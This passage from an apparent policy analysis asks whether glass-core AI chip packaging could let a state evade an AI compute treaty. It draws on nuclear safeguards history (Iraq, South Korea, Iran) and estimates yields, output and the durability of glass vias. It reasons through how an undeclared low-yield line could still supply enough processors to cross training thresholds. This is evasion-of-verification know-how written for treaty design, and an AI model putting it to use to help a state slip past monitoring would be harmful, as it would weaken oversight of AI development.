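One way to do so is to have an approved company package the die and attest to the result. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a finished package passes if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the limit for a package without HBM is higher, rising to 40 billion by 2029. The H100, by comparison, has 80 billion. The approved list reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* in June 2025 had more than 20 companies, including Intel, Samsung Electronics and the Japanese substrate maker Shinko.

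According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the rule lets some chip designers overcome the presumption themselves, but they must give the foundry information about their customers, which the foundry passes on to the Bureau. Under the rule's timetable, those designers have also had to apply for approval since 13 April 2026, and their interim status lasts only 180 days.

This rule is the closest that current law comes to monitoring AI chip packaging, and it would cover glass-core packages without mentioning glass. But it works only through foundries and packaging companies that follow US law. A country that made its own dies, or already had a stock of them, would not have to attest to anything, and a company that makes only substrates has no role in the rule.

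### Iraq's electromagnetic separators

A gap in a list matters only if states are willing to use what the list leaves out, even when it works badly, as Iraq did in the 1980s.

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238. A bomb needs uranium with a high share of the lighter uranium-235, and raising that share is called enrichment. Iraq mainly enriched uranium by bending a beam of its charged atoms with a magnet. The radius of an atom's path grows with the square root of its mass. With a radius of 1,200 mm, the two kinds of uranium land about 15 mm apart after half a turn. The United States enriched uranium this way in the Second World War and later published much of the technology.

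Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, lists the reasons Iraqi scientists favored the method in 1981. One was that the main equipment and software were not on international export-control lists, which made them easy to buy. The scientists also liked that the method was well documented, that they could build prototypes themselves, and that the machines had no fast-moving parts. They considered gas centrifuges more efficient but too difficult at the time. The gap in the export-control lists was therefore one of several reasons for favoring the method.

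The separators worked poorly. Iraq planned to install 90 at its main plant, Al Tarmiya, to make about 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. It had installed eight by the 1991 Gulf War. In their best month, these produced about 150 grams of uranium enriched to 4%, roughly a twentieth of their design output. The whole programme made about 1,300 grams of low-enriched uranium and 7 grams enriched above 20%. Together these contained about 73 grams of uranium-235, half a percent of the amount in the first 15 kg that Iraq wanted. Albright thinks Iraq could have fixed the machines, but only with more time and money.

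After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash programme to build a bomb from highly enriched reactor fuel that it had already declared to international inspectors. Diverting this fuel was quicker than fixing the faulty enrichment process that Iraq had spent years on. A state short of AI processors might likewise start with the ones it already had.

The separators were discovered only because Iraq lost the war and had to admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks nuclear sites. Some had been running at Tuwaitha, the research centre where the IAEA was already checking Iraq's declared reactor fuel. Even after the war, the inspectors were looking for something else. According to an IAEA article, one of their first aims was to trace a suspected centrifuge programme, based on tips from national governments.

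*IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Iraqi crews then buried the separation equipment, dug it up again and moved it between sites in convoys. The second inspection team tracked it to military camps but could not get in. While the inspectors waited at the front gate, a convoy left by the back, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots as team members photographed it. Iraq issued a fuller declaration on 7 July 1991.

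### Laser enrichment in South Korea and Iran

South Korea's case was much smaller. In early 2000, scientists at a state nuclear research institute used lasers to enrich uranium. The lasers, tuned to a colour that uranium-235 absorbs, strip electrons from its atoms in a hot vapour, and an electric field pulls those atoms onto a collector. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists fed in 3.5 kg of uranium metal and got 200 milligrams enriched to an average of 10.2% and a maximum of 77%.

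The institute was also using laser separation on gadolinium, thallium and ytterbium, which the IAEA does not monitor. The agency's ordinary inspections covered nuclear material and the places that held it, so they did not include a laser laboratory with no declared uranium. South Korea had to report the uranium, but it had not reported any of the uranium metal used in the experiments.

The IAEA asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. In February 2004 a stronger inspection agreement, called an Additional Protocol, came into force. South Korea then let inspectors in but would not allow them to take samples. In August it disclosed the experiments in its first declaration under the protocol, saying the government had learned of them only in June.

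Iran's laser work was more ambitious. *Lashkar Ab'ad*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a pilot plant where Iran planned to produce 5 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 7% in the first year. The plant used mostly foreign equipment. Iran experimented there on 22 kg of undeclared uranium metal from October 2002 to January 2003. It probably produced very little, since the tests lasted only about four months and an earlier laboratory had been designed to work with milligrams.

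Iran at first denied the IAEA access, removed some of the equipment, and said the site was for research on laser fusion and spectroscopy. Iran Watch's *Lashkar Ab'ad* reports that when inspectors entered the site in August 2003, they saw Iran making and testing copper vapour lasers but found no enrichment. Iran admitted the site's real purpose about two months later.

By then, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, already listed copper vapour lasers above a few tens of watts. The ones at Lashkar Ab'ad reached 100 watts, so the list covered them. Iran used a plausible civilian explanation as cover, and South Korea could have done the same. Iran's case may be closer to the glass-core case than Iraq's separators are, because a glass line can also make optical parts or display glass and has real customers for both.

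### How nuclear safeguards changed

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the facilities that governments declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that this system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and that Iraq's near success in building a nuclear weapon persuaded governments to strengthen it. The main result was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that a country can add to its ordinary inspection agreement.

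Countries that adopt the protocol must report much more, including nuclear fuel research that uses no nuclear material. The protocol also makes it politically easier for the IAEA to inspect a suspect site. Its annexes name both processes that Iraq, South Korea and Iran had hidden. A country must declare any work on making or assembling electromagnetic separators or laser-based enrichment systems, and it must report exports of listed equipment. Negotiators combined a list of named technologies with a wider duty to describe research.

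Inspectors also began testing dust for traces of nuclear material. In 1997, samples from a South Korean research reactor's shielded laboratory contained two particles of uranium with plutonium, left by an undeclared experiment 15 years earlier. South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment when the IAEA first raised the matter in 1999, and admitted it only in March 2004, after more samples.

The IAEA also compares what countries declare with public information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a database that collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to check. Krawec thinks researchers could build an AI version soon, without any government's permission. An inventory of data-centre hardware scores much lower, because no international body can require one. A tool registry would face the same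 obstacle.

Baker counts no known major failure of the strengthened system. That is encouraging, but states have made few known attempts to evade it, and the count excludes any programme that was never found. Even the intensive monitoring of Iraq in the 1990s was not meant to catch laboratory research or single prototype machines.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Inspectors looking for a packaging line would have no equivalent of the dust sampling used to detect nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track, as Baker notes, because they are rare and radioactive. A glass-core line leaves behind glass, copper and resin, as does any factory that makes circuit boards and displays.

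Packaging also comes at a different stage of production than Iraq's separators did. Baker describes getting weapon-grade material as the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, with design and assembly relatively simple. Iraq's separators were therefore a way around that step. For AI chips, the hardest steps are making the processor dies and the memory, and a glass core helps with neither. A packaging line outside the registry would be more like an undeclared bomb-assembly workshop, which is much less useful to a state whose nuclear material is under inspection.

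In another respect the comparison understates the risk, because a state needs many kilograms of enriched uranium for even one weapon, while each AI processor is useful on its own. A few hundred could train a model beyond the MIRI draft's upper limit. Iraq's eight separators ran at a twentieth of their planned output and brought it almost no closer to a bomb, but a packaging line that fell as far short of its planned output would still produce working processors.

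## What yields do makers report, and how many packages could a poor line produce?

No company seems to have published a measured yield for a glass-core substrate. Makers announce start dates, plant capacities and samples that have passed a test, and several have postponed their start dates more than once. A state that wanted only a few hundred packages could tolerate a much lower yield than these companies can, so their slow progress is only weak evidence that the state would fail. One has to assume a range of yields and calculate the output to judge how poor a line could be and still make enough packages to matter.

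### Where the makers stood in late 2026

For several years, Absolics has been the maker closest to selling a product. It built a $600 million plant in Covington, Georgia, and originally planned volume production for the first half of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. In May 2026, TrendForce's *SKC Said to Speed Glass Substrate Mass Production by Year-End* (2026) cited Korean press reports that Absolics had finished its electrical tests and entered a "yield stabilization stage". AMD and Amazon Web Services were reportedly testing prototypes, and production could begin by year-end.

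Later news was more modest. In July SKC, the parent company of Absolics, said samples were going through reliability tests in Taiwan. In August Absolics decided to raise about 400 billion won (roughly $260 million) to pay for product evaluation and customer certification (이데일리, *SKC 앱솔릭스, 4000억원 규모 유상증자…글라스기판 상업화 자금 확보*, 2026). In late October SKC said it would concentrate on reliability tests and on securing yield (김, *SKC, 3Q 영업손실 496억…말레이 동박 공장 가동 비용 반영*, 2026), so Absolics had probably not stabilised its yield in May. Absolics is also developing a simpler substrate for mobile communications, with no components embedded in the glass, but in October it was still discussing a proof of concept with the customer.

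Samsung Electro-Mechanics has run a pilot line in Sejong since late 2024. For volume production it has set up Glassem, a joint venture with a Korean subsidiary of Sumitomo Chemical, to make drilled and metallised cores for Samsung's own substrate line. Glassem formally launched in early December 2026, according to 이데일리's *AI 반도체 판 바꿀 유리기판…삼성전기, 합작사 공식 출범 양산 채비* (2026). In July Samsung told investors that some customers were evaluating its samples and that the business would start in earnest in 2028, according to 권's *삼성전기 "日 합작사 연내 출범…2028년 유리기판 사업 본격화"* (2026).

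Less than three weeks later, news came that a prototype had failed a reliability test at a large maker of communications chips, so Samsung had to redesign it and apply for certification again. 李's *三星电机玻璃基板量产时间表三度推迟，最早2028年才能投产* cites unnamed sources for this, through the Korean trade outlet The Elec. It also reports that Glassem's schedule had slipped at least three times since the company first told equipment suppliers to get ready in November 2025.

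In October Samsung sent letters of intent to equipment suppliers, including LPKF for the laser step, asking for delivery to Pyeongtaek from the second half of 2027, according to 윤 (2026), in *삼성전기 유리기판 공급망 윤곽…레이저 LPKF, 식각 태성, 검사는 테크밸리·이노메트리*. In July it had planned to have a working plant by then. 윤 describes the line as a test of whether Samsung can mass-produce glass substrates at all, and notes that nobody has yet commercialised them.

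Samsung's spending suggests it expects to sell more conventional substrates than glass-core ones. It is putting 6.78 trillion won into more capacity for conventional substrates in Korea and Vietnam (황, 2026, *삼성전기 "내년 MLCC 매출 절반 이상 LTA로"*), about 14 times the 482 billion won planned for Glassem.

Intel booted a computer that used a glass-core substrate in early 2025, and it reported no small cracks in the larger sample it showed in January 2026. It has not announced a production date. In June 2026 it said it would build a $3.3 billion glass-substrate factory in India with 3D Glass Solutions, according to *China's BOE Rises After Kicking Off Pilot Operations* (Wang, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai.

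In Japan, Dai Nippon Printing started a pilot line in December 2025, planned to ship samples from early 2026, and aims for mass production in its 2028 financial year. Shinko, which makes resin substrates for Intel and others, has shown a glass sample with 22 layers of copper wiring.

BOE matters most to a treaty body because it is Chinese and its pilot line is already running. Yicai reports that BOE began research in 2020, spent 390 million yuan on an experimental platform in 2022, and put 993 million yuan (about $147 million) into the pilot line in 2024. The line started operating in the first half of 2026, and BOE has sent samples to customers in China. In June the line's yield was still too low for mass production, according to *BOE says glass-based packaging substrate pilot line has yet to reach mass-production yield* (Wang, 2026). An analyst at the consultancy Sigmaintell told Yicai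 that BOE was unlikely to start mass production before 2028.

By October BOE had made 24-layer samples more than 100 mm on a side, which it said had passed several reliability tests, according to DIGITIMES's *BOE's 24-layer glass substrates reach AI chip packaging trials* (2026). These results don't show BOE's yield, because a company can send its best few substrates and scrap the rest. But they suggest that a Chinese company can make some working substrates as large as the one Nvidia was planning for Rubin Ultra.

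More than ten Chinese companies work on glass substrates, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Narrows Glass Substrate Gap with South Korea* (2026). It quotes someone at a company that partners with one of them, who says China has nearly caught up with South Korea in making the holes. That person has a reason to overstate China's progress, but BOE's samples are consistent with the claim.

| Maker | Stage in late 2026 | Date for volume production | What it has disclosed about yield |
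|---|---|---|---|
| Absolics | Customer samples in reliability tests | End of 2026, originally early 2024 | Still "securing" it in October |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Pilot line running, equipment chosen for a larger one | 2028 | Nothing |
| Intel | Demonstration packages | None announced; analysts expect about 2030 | Nothing measured |
| Dai Nippon Printing | Pilot line running | Financial year 2028 | Nothing |
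| LG Innotek | Prototypes | 2027 to 2028 | Nothing |
| BOE | Pilot line running, samples with customers | None announced; an analyst expects 2028 at the earliest | Below mass-production level in June |

The dates in the table are for volume production. Samples come much sooner. Dai Nippon Printing, for example, expected to ship some within a few months of starting its pilot line but planned on more than two years to reach mass production. Most of that time goes into raising yield, cutting costs and satisfying customers. A government that had its own dies and was willing to waste glass could start packaging at the stage when a commercial maker is still shipping samples.

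### What the makers' remarks reveal about yield

Tom's Hardware cites Korean industry reporting that rates the maturity of Samsung's glass technology at 40 out of 100. This score is a judgement of readiness, not a yield.

Early production runs at Absolics broke hundreds of panels every couple of days, according to MIT Technology Review, as cited by Tom's Hardware. The plant's stated capacity of 12,000 square metres a year is about 125 panels a day, or 250 every two days, if the panels measure 510 by 515 mm. The plant was therefore breaking panels about as fast as it would process them at full output. Either most of its panels broke, or it was running very large numbers of bare sheets through the machines to find out where they broke. The yield can't be calculated without knowing how many panels were started.

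Small cracks are harder to deal with than broken panels because a cracked panel can continue through production. Wang (2026), in *LG Innotek tackles glass substrate microcrack issue*, calls these cracks one of the technology's toughest yield problems and reports that LG Innotek is using its own AI software to address them.

A dozen panels might yield a few hundred substrates, but that figure leaves out the glass that a state starting from nothing would probably break while learning. If its engineers broke 100 panels a day for 100 working days, they would use 10,000 panels, or about 2,600 square metres of glass. That many panels could be cut from about 625 of the large sheets that display factories use by the tens of thousands each month. The state would not run short of glass, but its engineers would lose nearly five months.

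### One bad hole in 100,000

The holes put the strictest limit on yield because there are so many of them. A package about 55 mm square, roughly the size of Nvidia's H100, would have about 50,000 holes if they were a quarter of a millimetre apart. If each hole fails with probability p, independently of the others, and all n holes have to work, then the share of good cores is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a core has 50,000 holes and one hole in 100,000 fails, the exponent is −0.5 and about 61% of cores are good. If one in 10,000 fails, the exponent is −5 and fewer than 1% are good. The German group that filled glass holes with gold for ion traps had 2 to 11 failures per 1,000 holes, so a core made at that failure rate would have at least 100 dead holes on average.

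Real packages don't need every hole to work, because neighbouring power and ground holes can take over from one that fails. The links between processor and memory stay in the interposer or bridge above the core. The signals that need their own wire through the core are mainly traffic to other chips, plus clocks and control signals. An H100-class package might need about 1,000 holes for these signals, and 10,000 would be a cautious estimate.

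| Chance that a hole fails | All 50,000 must work | 10,000 must work | 1,000 must work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically none | Practically none | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 37% | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 61% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

The right-hand column is probably the most accurate for holes that merely fail to conduct, but it is too optimistic for other faults. A crack can spread from a power hole as easily as from a signal hole, and stray copper that connects power to ground ruins the package wherever it is.

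The formula also assumes that holes fail at random. In practice failures cluster, which raises yield for a given number of bad holes. A patch of dirt or a bubble in the plating bath may spoil dozens of holes on one core and none on the next. Each ion-trap chip had 141 tested holes, so random failures at the group's rates would have spoiled about 25 to 79% of the chips, but only 15 to 38% failed.

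A manufacturer can also catch faults early. The Korean company SD Optics has developed a system that checks every spot the laser has marked and sends faulty ones back for another pulse. In an interview with 권 (2026), *서청수 에스디옵틱스 대표 “유리기판 상용화, 불량 찾아 고치는 기술이 좌우”*, its chief executive, Seo Cheong-su, argues that a fault missed at this stage may be found only after etching and plating, when the maker has to scrap the whole substrate. His company sells inspection equipment, but the arithmetic supports his argument. A panel of 64 such packages has 3.2 million holes. If missing marks were the only fault, finding and repairing nine in ten of them would cut the failure rate from one hole in 10,000 to one in 100,000. If a package needs every hole to work, package yield would rise from under 1% to 61%. Re-marking would not prevent voids or cracks, which form later.

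A small line has an advantage in inspection because it can work slowly. A factory that processes hundreds of panels a day needs a machine that checks millions of holes in minutes, but technicians with a dozen panels could spend days on each one with an ordinary automated microscope.

The build-up layers are added after the holes are made, and their losses multiply in the same way. If 98% of substrates survive each of 20 layers, 67% survive them all. At 95% per layer, 36% survive, and at 90%, 12%. Resin-core makers face the same compounding losses but have had decades to improve each step. An established substrate company that switched to glass would keep much of that experience, but a display maker or a new state workshop would have to acquire it.

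Combining these losses gives a rough estimate for a bad line. If half the panels break, 37% of the cores on the rest have good enough holes, and 36% of those get through the build-up, the core yield before the dies are attached is about 6.6%. Each panel started then gives about four good substrates out of a possible 64. To make 390, the line would need to start about 93 panels, or 24 square metres of glass. No commercial maker could stay in business on such a yield, but the output would be large enough to matter under the MIRI draft.

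### How much could existing lines make?

Tom's Hardware writes that the Absolics plant's 12,000 square metres a year would be enough for two to three million H100-sized packages. That area is about 45,700 panels of 510 by 515 mm. Each panel has room for eight rows of eight packages, with space for saw cuts and handling edges, so the plant could start about 2.9 million packages a year. Two million good packages would require a yield of 68%, and three million would require slightly above 100%.

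So the range applies to a mature plant running at full speed, a stage Absolics has not yet reached. It also applies only to small packages. At 78 by 77 mm, the size of Intel's sample, a panel holds 36 packages and the plant could start about 1.6 million a year. At 100 mm square, a panel holds 16 and the total falls to about 730,000.

A treaty body would care more about a line a tenth or a hundredth of that size. To make 100,000 good 55 mm cores a year, a line needs about 260 panels a month at 50% yield and 1,300 at 10%. BOE's pilot line is somewhere in this range, depending on what it processes. Wang of Yicai gives its capacity as 1,000 "wafers" a month but not their size.

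The size of each piece makes a large difference, because a round 200 mm wafer has room for only about five packages and a 300 mm wafer for about 15. Panels seem the most likely, because the samples BOE showed in October were more than 100 mm on a side. A 200 mm wafer would hold only one of them, and a 300 mm wafer four at most. The word "wafers" may also be a loose translation, since the Chinese counting word 片 is used for both wafers and sheets. The table gives all three possibilities, for 12,000 pieces a year.

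| If the "wafers" are | Packages on each | Packages started a year | Good at 50% | Good at 10% | Good at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panels, 510 by 515 mm | 64 | 768,000 | 384,000 | 76,800 | 7,700 |
| Round wafers, 300 mm | 15 | 180,000 | 90,000 | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| Round wafers, 200 mm | 5 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 600 |

Even the table's bottom right-hand figure, which combines the smallest wafers with a very low yield, is more than the roughly 390 H100s that would cross the draft's upper limit in a month. BOE disclosed its line to investors, so inspectors would know where to find it, but the table shows roughly what an undeclared line of the same size could produce. Such a line would cost much less than the chips it packaged. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 10,000 H100s would be worth more than twice what BOE spent on its pilot line.

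These are upper limits for the core alone. They assume the line runs all year, the rest of the substrate process keeps up, and there are enough dies for every good core. The last assumption is the least likely to hold for a state cut off from foreign chips.

### Wasting glass or wasting dies

When a plant finds a fault in a core before attaching the dies, it loses only some glass, copper, film and labour, plus any silicon bridges already embedded in the substrate. If the package fails after the dies are attached, the plant usually loses the processor and all its memory as well.

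Suppose a state wants 1,000 working packages, each with one processor die and five working stacks of HBM, as in the H100. With a core yield of 10% and an assembly yield of 90%, it has to start about 11,100 cores on 174 panels, and it uses about 1,110 processor dies and 5,600 stacks. With a core yield of 90% and an assembly yield of 10%, it needs the same number of cores and panels but 10,000 processor dies and 50,000 stacks. The extra 44,000 stacks would be far harder to obtain than the 46 square metres of glass that both cases require.

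Poor assembly yield is therefore a much more serious problem than poor core yield, and can make the whole effort fail. A line that was short of dies would reject every doubtful core, which would lower core yield further but protect the dies. It could also heat and cool the finished substrates several times before attaching dies, so that weak substrates cracked first. Packaging plants also commonly practise on dummy dies, which have the right size and contacts but no working circuits. This practice would use up substrates but no real processors.

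Such a line could not easily screen out flaws that show up only when the dies are attached, such as a seam in a copper via or a tiny edge crack that grows when soldering heats the package. The line would lose the same share of its dies as the share of accepted cores with these flaws, whether that was 2% or half. The most useful figure for a treaty body assessing a glass-core line is therefore the share of accepted cores that fail during or after assembly. No maker has published it, and the failure of Samsung's prototype at a customer suggests that substrates which look good in the factory can still fail later.

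The flatness of glass may also help assembly, because it makes every bump easier to join. On large packages, a mature glass line might well lose fewer dies than a resin one. An early line would have both flatness and hidden cracks, and it is unknown which would affect yield more.

### How many packages would matter?

How many packages a state would need depends on how much training a treaty is trying to prevent. The figure of 390 H100s to reach 10^24 operations in a month assumes 8-bit arithmetic at half the chip's peak speed, as in the MIRI draft. Developers have more often trained in 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is half as fast. If it also runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak, which is fairly typical for large training runs, it performs about 10^21 operations in a month, and reaching 10^24 takes about 1,000 H100s. With chips a quarter as fast, a state would need about 1,600–4,000 packages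 instead of 390–1,000.

Every figure is 100 times larger for 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Training at that scale in a month would take between 39,000 and 100,000 H100-class processors.

The one-month deadline is arbitrary, though, and a government could train on fewer chips for longer. Suppose a line delivers r working packages a month, and N packages would finish the training in one month. After t months the government has rt packages, and the training then takes N/(rt) months. The total time, t + N/(rt), is shortest when t = √(N/r), where it equals 2√(N/r). The table applies this formula to four sizes of line, assuming 64 packages per panel and a core yield of 10%. It leaves out assembly losses and the time needed to build the data centre.

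| Working packages a month | Panels started a month | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 12 to 20 months | 10 to 17 years |
| 100 | 16 | 4 to 6 months | 3 to 5 years |
| 1,000 | 160 | 1 to 2 months | 12 to 20 months |
| 8,300 (100,000 a year) | 1,300 | 2 to 3 weeks | 4 to 7 months |

Because of the square root, a line with a tenth of the output takes only about three times as long, so poor yield is a weaker protection than it seems. If the core yield in the second row fell from 10% to 1%, the state could avoid any delay by starting 160 panels a month instead of 16. Without the extra panels, it would still reach 10^24 in 12 to 20 months.

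A state would need little more than a laboratory to cross the lower threshold. Sixteen panels a month is less than one every working day, and a few technicians with one laser, a bath and a borrowed plating line could plausibly manage it once they had learned the process. Treaty drafters who set a limit as low as the MIRI draft's could not count on low yields or small output to make early glass lines harmless.

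To reach 10^26 within two years, a state would need something like the third row of the table, with 160 panels a month at a 10% yield or 1,600 at 1%. That is a factory about the size of BOE's pilot line or a fraction of it, with regular deliveries of film and chemicals, waste treatment and probably a few hundred staff. The state would also need a data centre for at least 6,000 processors, which would be much easier to notice than the glass line.

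Die supply also becomes a constraint at this scale. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 processor dies the size of the H100's. The 1,000 packages in the slower case for 10^24 would take about 17 wafers if every die worked, or 34 if half did, and 5,000 stacks of HBM. A stockpile could cover that. A month-long run to 10^26 would take 650 to 1,700 wafers if every die worked, and 195,000 to 500,000 stacks. Only a working advanced fab and one of the few memory makers could supply those quantities, and the MIRI draft would monitor both.

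## Would the packages last long enough to be useful?

A package that works when it is made may still fail after a few months of training. Every time a processor heats up or cools down, its parts expand or shrink by different amounts, which strains the package. Resin and copper can stretch a little, which relieves some of the strain. Glass hardly stretches before it breaks, so a flaw that would be harmless in a resin core can ruin a glass one.

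Commercial buyers expect several years of service, but an undeclared training project might need only a year or two. Tests on simpler glass parts suggest that a well-made core would probably survive that long, though no maker seems to have published lifetime data for a complete processor package with a glass core. The solder joints between the package and its circuit board could wear out before the glass does.

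### The stress around a copper via

A simple elastic model treats a via as a long copper cylinder bonded to a wide sheet of glass. If nothing held the copper, warming it by ΔT would make its radius R grow by α_c ΔT R, where α_c is copper's expansion per degree. The hole on its own would grow by α_g ΔT R, which is less, so the copper presses on the glass with some pressure p. This pressure squeezes the copper back by pR(1 − ν_c)/E_c and widens the hole by pR(1 + ν_g)/E_g. Here E is a material's stiffness, and ν, Poisson's ratio, measures how much the material narrows when something stretches it. The copper and glass still have to meet at the wall, so the two radii must match, and R drops out:

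p = (α_c − α_g) ΔT / [(1 + ν_g)/E_g + (1 − ν_c)/E_c]

For an expansion mismatch of 13 parts per million per degree and a temperature rise of 100 °C, the numerator is 0.0013. Glass has a stiffness of 75 gigapascals and a Poisson's ratio of 0.22, and copper has a stiffness of 120 gigapascals and a Poisson's ratio of 0.34, so the two terms in the denominator are 0.0163 and 0.0055 per gigapascal. The pressure is therefore about 60 megapascals (MPa).

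The pressure also stretches the glass around the hole. The tension is 60 MPa at the wall and falls with the square of the distance from the via's centre. It pulls open cracks that run outward from the hole. When the package cools below its stress-free temperature, the forces reverse and the copper pulls inward on the wall.

The stress depends on the type of glass. Noack gives a thermal expansion of about 7 ppm/°C for core glass, which lowers the stress to about 49 MPa. Display glass, at about 3 ppm/°C, raises it to 67 MPa.

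Whether 60 MPa breaks the glass depends on the flaws in the wall. *Numerical Investigation of Crack Suppression Strategies in Ultra-Thin Glass Substrates* (Le, Yoo and Choa, 2025) reports that a crack in borosilicate glass needs 8 joules per square metre to grow in air, but only about 2 in water. Under a uniform tension σ, a shallow surface crack of depth a releases about 1.25πσ²a/E of energy per square metre, where E is the glass's Young's modulus. At 60 MPa, a crack would therefore start to grow once it was about 36 microns deep in air or 9 microns in water. The real depths would be somewhat greater, because the tension falls with distance from the wall.

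Holes made with a laser and an etching bath should have a comfortable margin. Lee and colleagues measured such holes and found an average roughness of less than a micron. A hole that a carbon dioxide laser melted through the glass, leaving cracks in the wall, might have no margin.

The formula leaves out several effects that matter in a real core. Copper yields and slowly creeps, which relieves stress. Plating and annealing leave stress behind before the package is switched on. Stresses from neighbouring vias also add together. Midway between two vias whose centres are two diameters apart, each contributes a quarter of its wall tension in the same direction, for a total of 30 MPa, and a crack can run from one hole to the next.

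The formula's largest omission is the stress at the ends of the via, where copper, glass and surface wiring meet at a corner. Wang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Mechanisms Investigation of Through Glass via (TGV)*, simulated vias cycled between −55 and 150 °C and found a stress of 370 MPa near this corner, about three times what the formula gives for the same temperature range. The exact figure is unreliable because calculated stress at a sharp corner depends on how finely the simulation divides the material. But the glass in their experiments also cracked near the corners.

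### Copper that pushes out or peels away

Copper also bulges out of the open ends of a via when heated. Wang and colleagues heated vias to 400 °C, and the bulge grew from 0.61 microns after 5 minutes to 1.21 microns after 30. The glass cracked at the top corner within the first 5 minutes. Since a working processor stays far cooler than 400 °C, most of this danger arises in the factory, where polishing can remove the bulge but not the crack.

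Cooling can instead pull the copper off the wall. The copper sticks only weakly because glass is smooth and chemically stable, as *Microscopic Mechanism of Glass Surface Activation, Annealing and Etching* explains. Zhang and colleagues point out that very smooth walls contain few flaws that could start a crack, but also give the copper less to grip. The adhesion layer under the copper helps it stick, and some makers add a soft polymer layer to absorb part of the strain.

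Peeling tends to cause damage gradually. In one set of stacked glass parts that Zhang and colleagues describe, the average resistance of a via rose from 9.11 to 9.97 thousandths of an ohm after thermal cycling, an increase of 9%. That would hardly affect a processor. *Evolution of Electrical Transmission Characteristics* (2025) reports that glass vias lost little performance under heat as cracks grew in their copper. Silicon vias got much worse when the copper squeezed out and touched the surrounding silicon, which conducts. Glass vias avoid that failure because glass is an insulator.

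### Splits from the cut edge

Le and colleagues simulated how the build-up layers pull on the glass edge as they cool. They modelled half-metre panels of borosilicate glass, most of them 210 microns thick, with up to four wiring layers on each side. A crack just under the glass surface was much more dangerous than one halfway down, because the peeling stress at its tip reached 315 MPa, compared with 132 MPa for the deeper crack.

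In a simulation, the energy available to drive the crack rose in proportion to the number of layers and passed the limit for wet glass at four layers. Intel's January 2026 sample had ten layers on each side. If the trend continued, ten layers would release at least 5 joules per square metre, above the limit for wet glass but below the limit for dry glass. Thicker glass would not help much, because the energy differed by about 5% between 210 and 500 microns. The simulation did not include repeated heating in service.

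Edge coatings considerably reduce the danger of cracking. In the case Tom's Hardware reported, a coating cut the edge stress from 95 to 49 MPa. The energy that drives a crack is proportional to the square of the stress, so it would fall by almost three quarters. By the same formula, the depth at which a flaw in wet glass starts to grow into a crack would rise from under 4 microns to about 13. Le and colleagues treat flaws of 2 to 50 microns as typical of making holes in glass and cutting it, so a coated edge could still split from one of the larger flaws.

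TrendForce's *Glass Substrate Development* reports that Intel's sample did not split during manufacture. But a new package has not yet gone through months of heating and cooling.

Le and colleagues also found that leaving at least 300 microns between the outermost via and the edge of the glass helped prevent splitting. Glasses with higher expansion resisted splitting better too, because they shrink more like the layers on top. Higher-expansion glass also has less stress around the vias. A state that bought ordinary display glass because it was easy to get would be getting one of the less durable options.

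### Bending, and the joints underneath

A package that bends too far in service can break its connections. *Designing High-Performance and Thermally Feasible Multi-Chiplet Architectures enabled by Non-bendable Glass Interposer* sets a limit of 150 microns. The main term in its formula grows with the square of the distance from the centre, so a 100 mm package would bend about 3.3 times as much as a 55 mm package built the same way. A core that halves the bending therefore allows a package about 1.4 times as wide within the same limit. This matters a good deal to a company planning very large packages, but less for a package the size of Nvidia's H100, which resin cores already keep flat enough.

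Unimicron, a Taiwanese substrate maker, simulated a chip on a glass core and on a resin core. With glass, the small bumps under the chip strained less, but the solder joints between the package and the circuit board strained more than twice as much, according to 3D InCites' *IFTLE 648 Unimicron Glass Core Substrates and Hybrid Bonding* (2025).

The circuit board strains the solder because it expands by about 18 parts per million per degree, more than the package does. An earlier Unimicron simulation, described in 3D InCites' *IFTLE 613 Solder Joint Reliability of Glass Core Substrate Assemblies* (2024), shows this difference bending the whole assembly at 85 °C, even with a resin core. A glass core makes the difference larger. When a 55 mm package with a display-glass core warms by 55 °C, the board under its corner moves about 32 microns farther from the centre than the glass does, if both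 can expand freely. With core glass that expands by 7 parts per million per degree, the gap is 24 microns. For a 100 mm package, the gaps are 58 and 43 microns. The solder has to absorb much of this movement each time the processor heats up.

Unimicron also tried joining the chip to the substrate by pressing copper pads directly together, without solder. This reduced the strain in the board joints from 19% to 16% per cycle, which Unimicron still considered high. It recommends glass whose thermal expansion is closer to the board's than to the chip's. That weakens one of the main arguments for glass, that its expansion can match silicon's.

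### Heat and current

Glass conducts heat about 130 times worse than silicon, according to the glass-interposer paper. This is a serious problem for an interposer, because the glass would replace silicon that spreads heat. A glass core replaces resin, which also conducts heat poorly, so it affects cooling much less. Most of the heat leaves through the cooler on top of the dies anyway.

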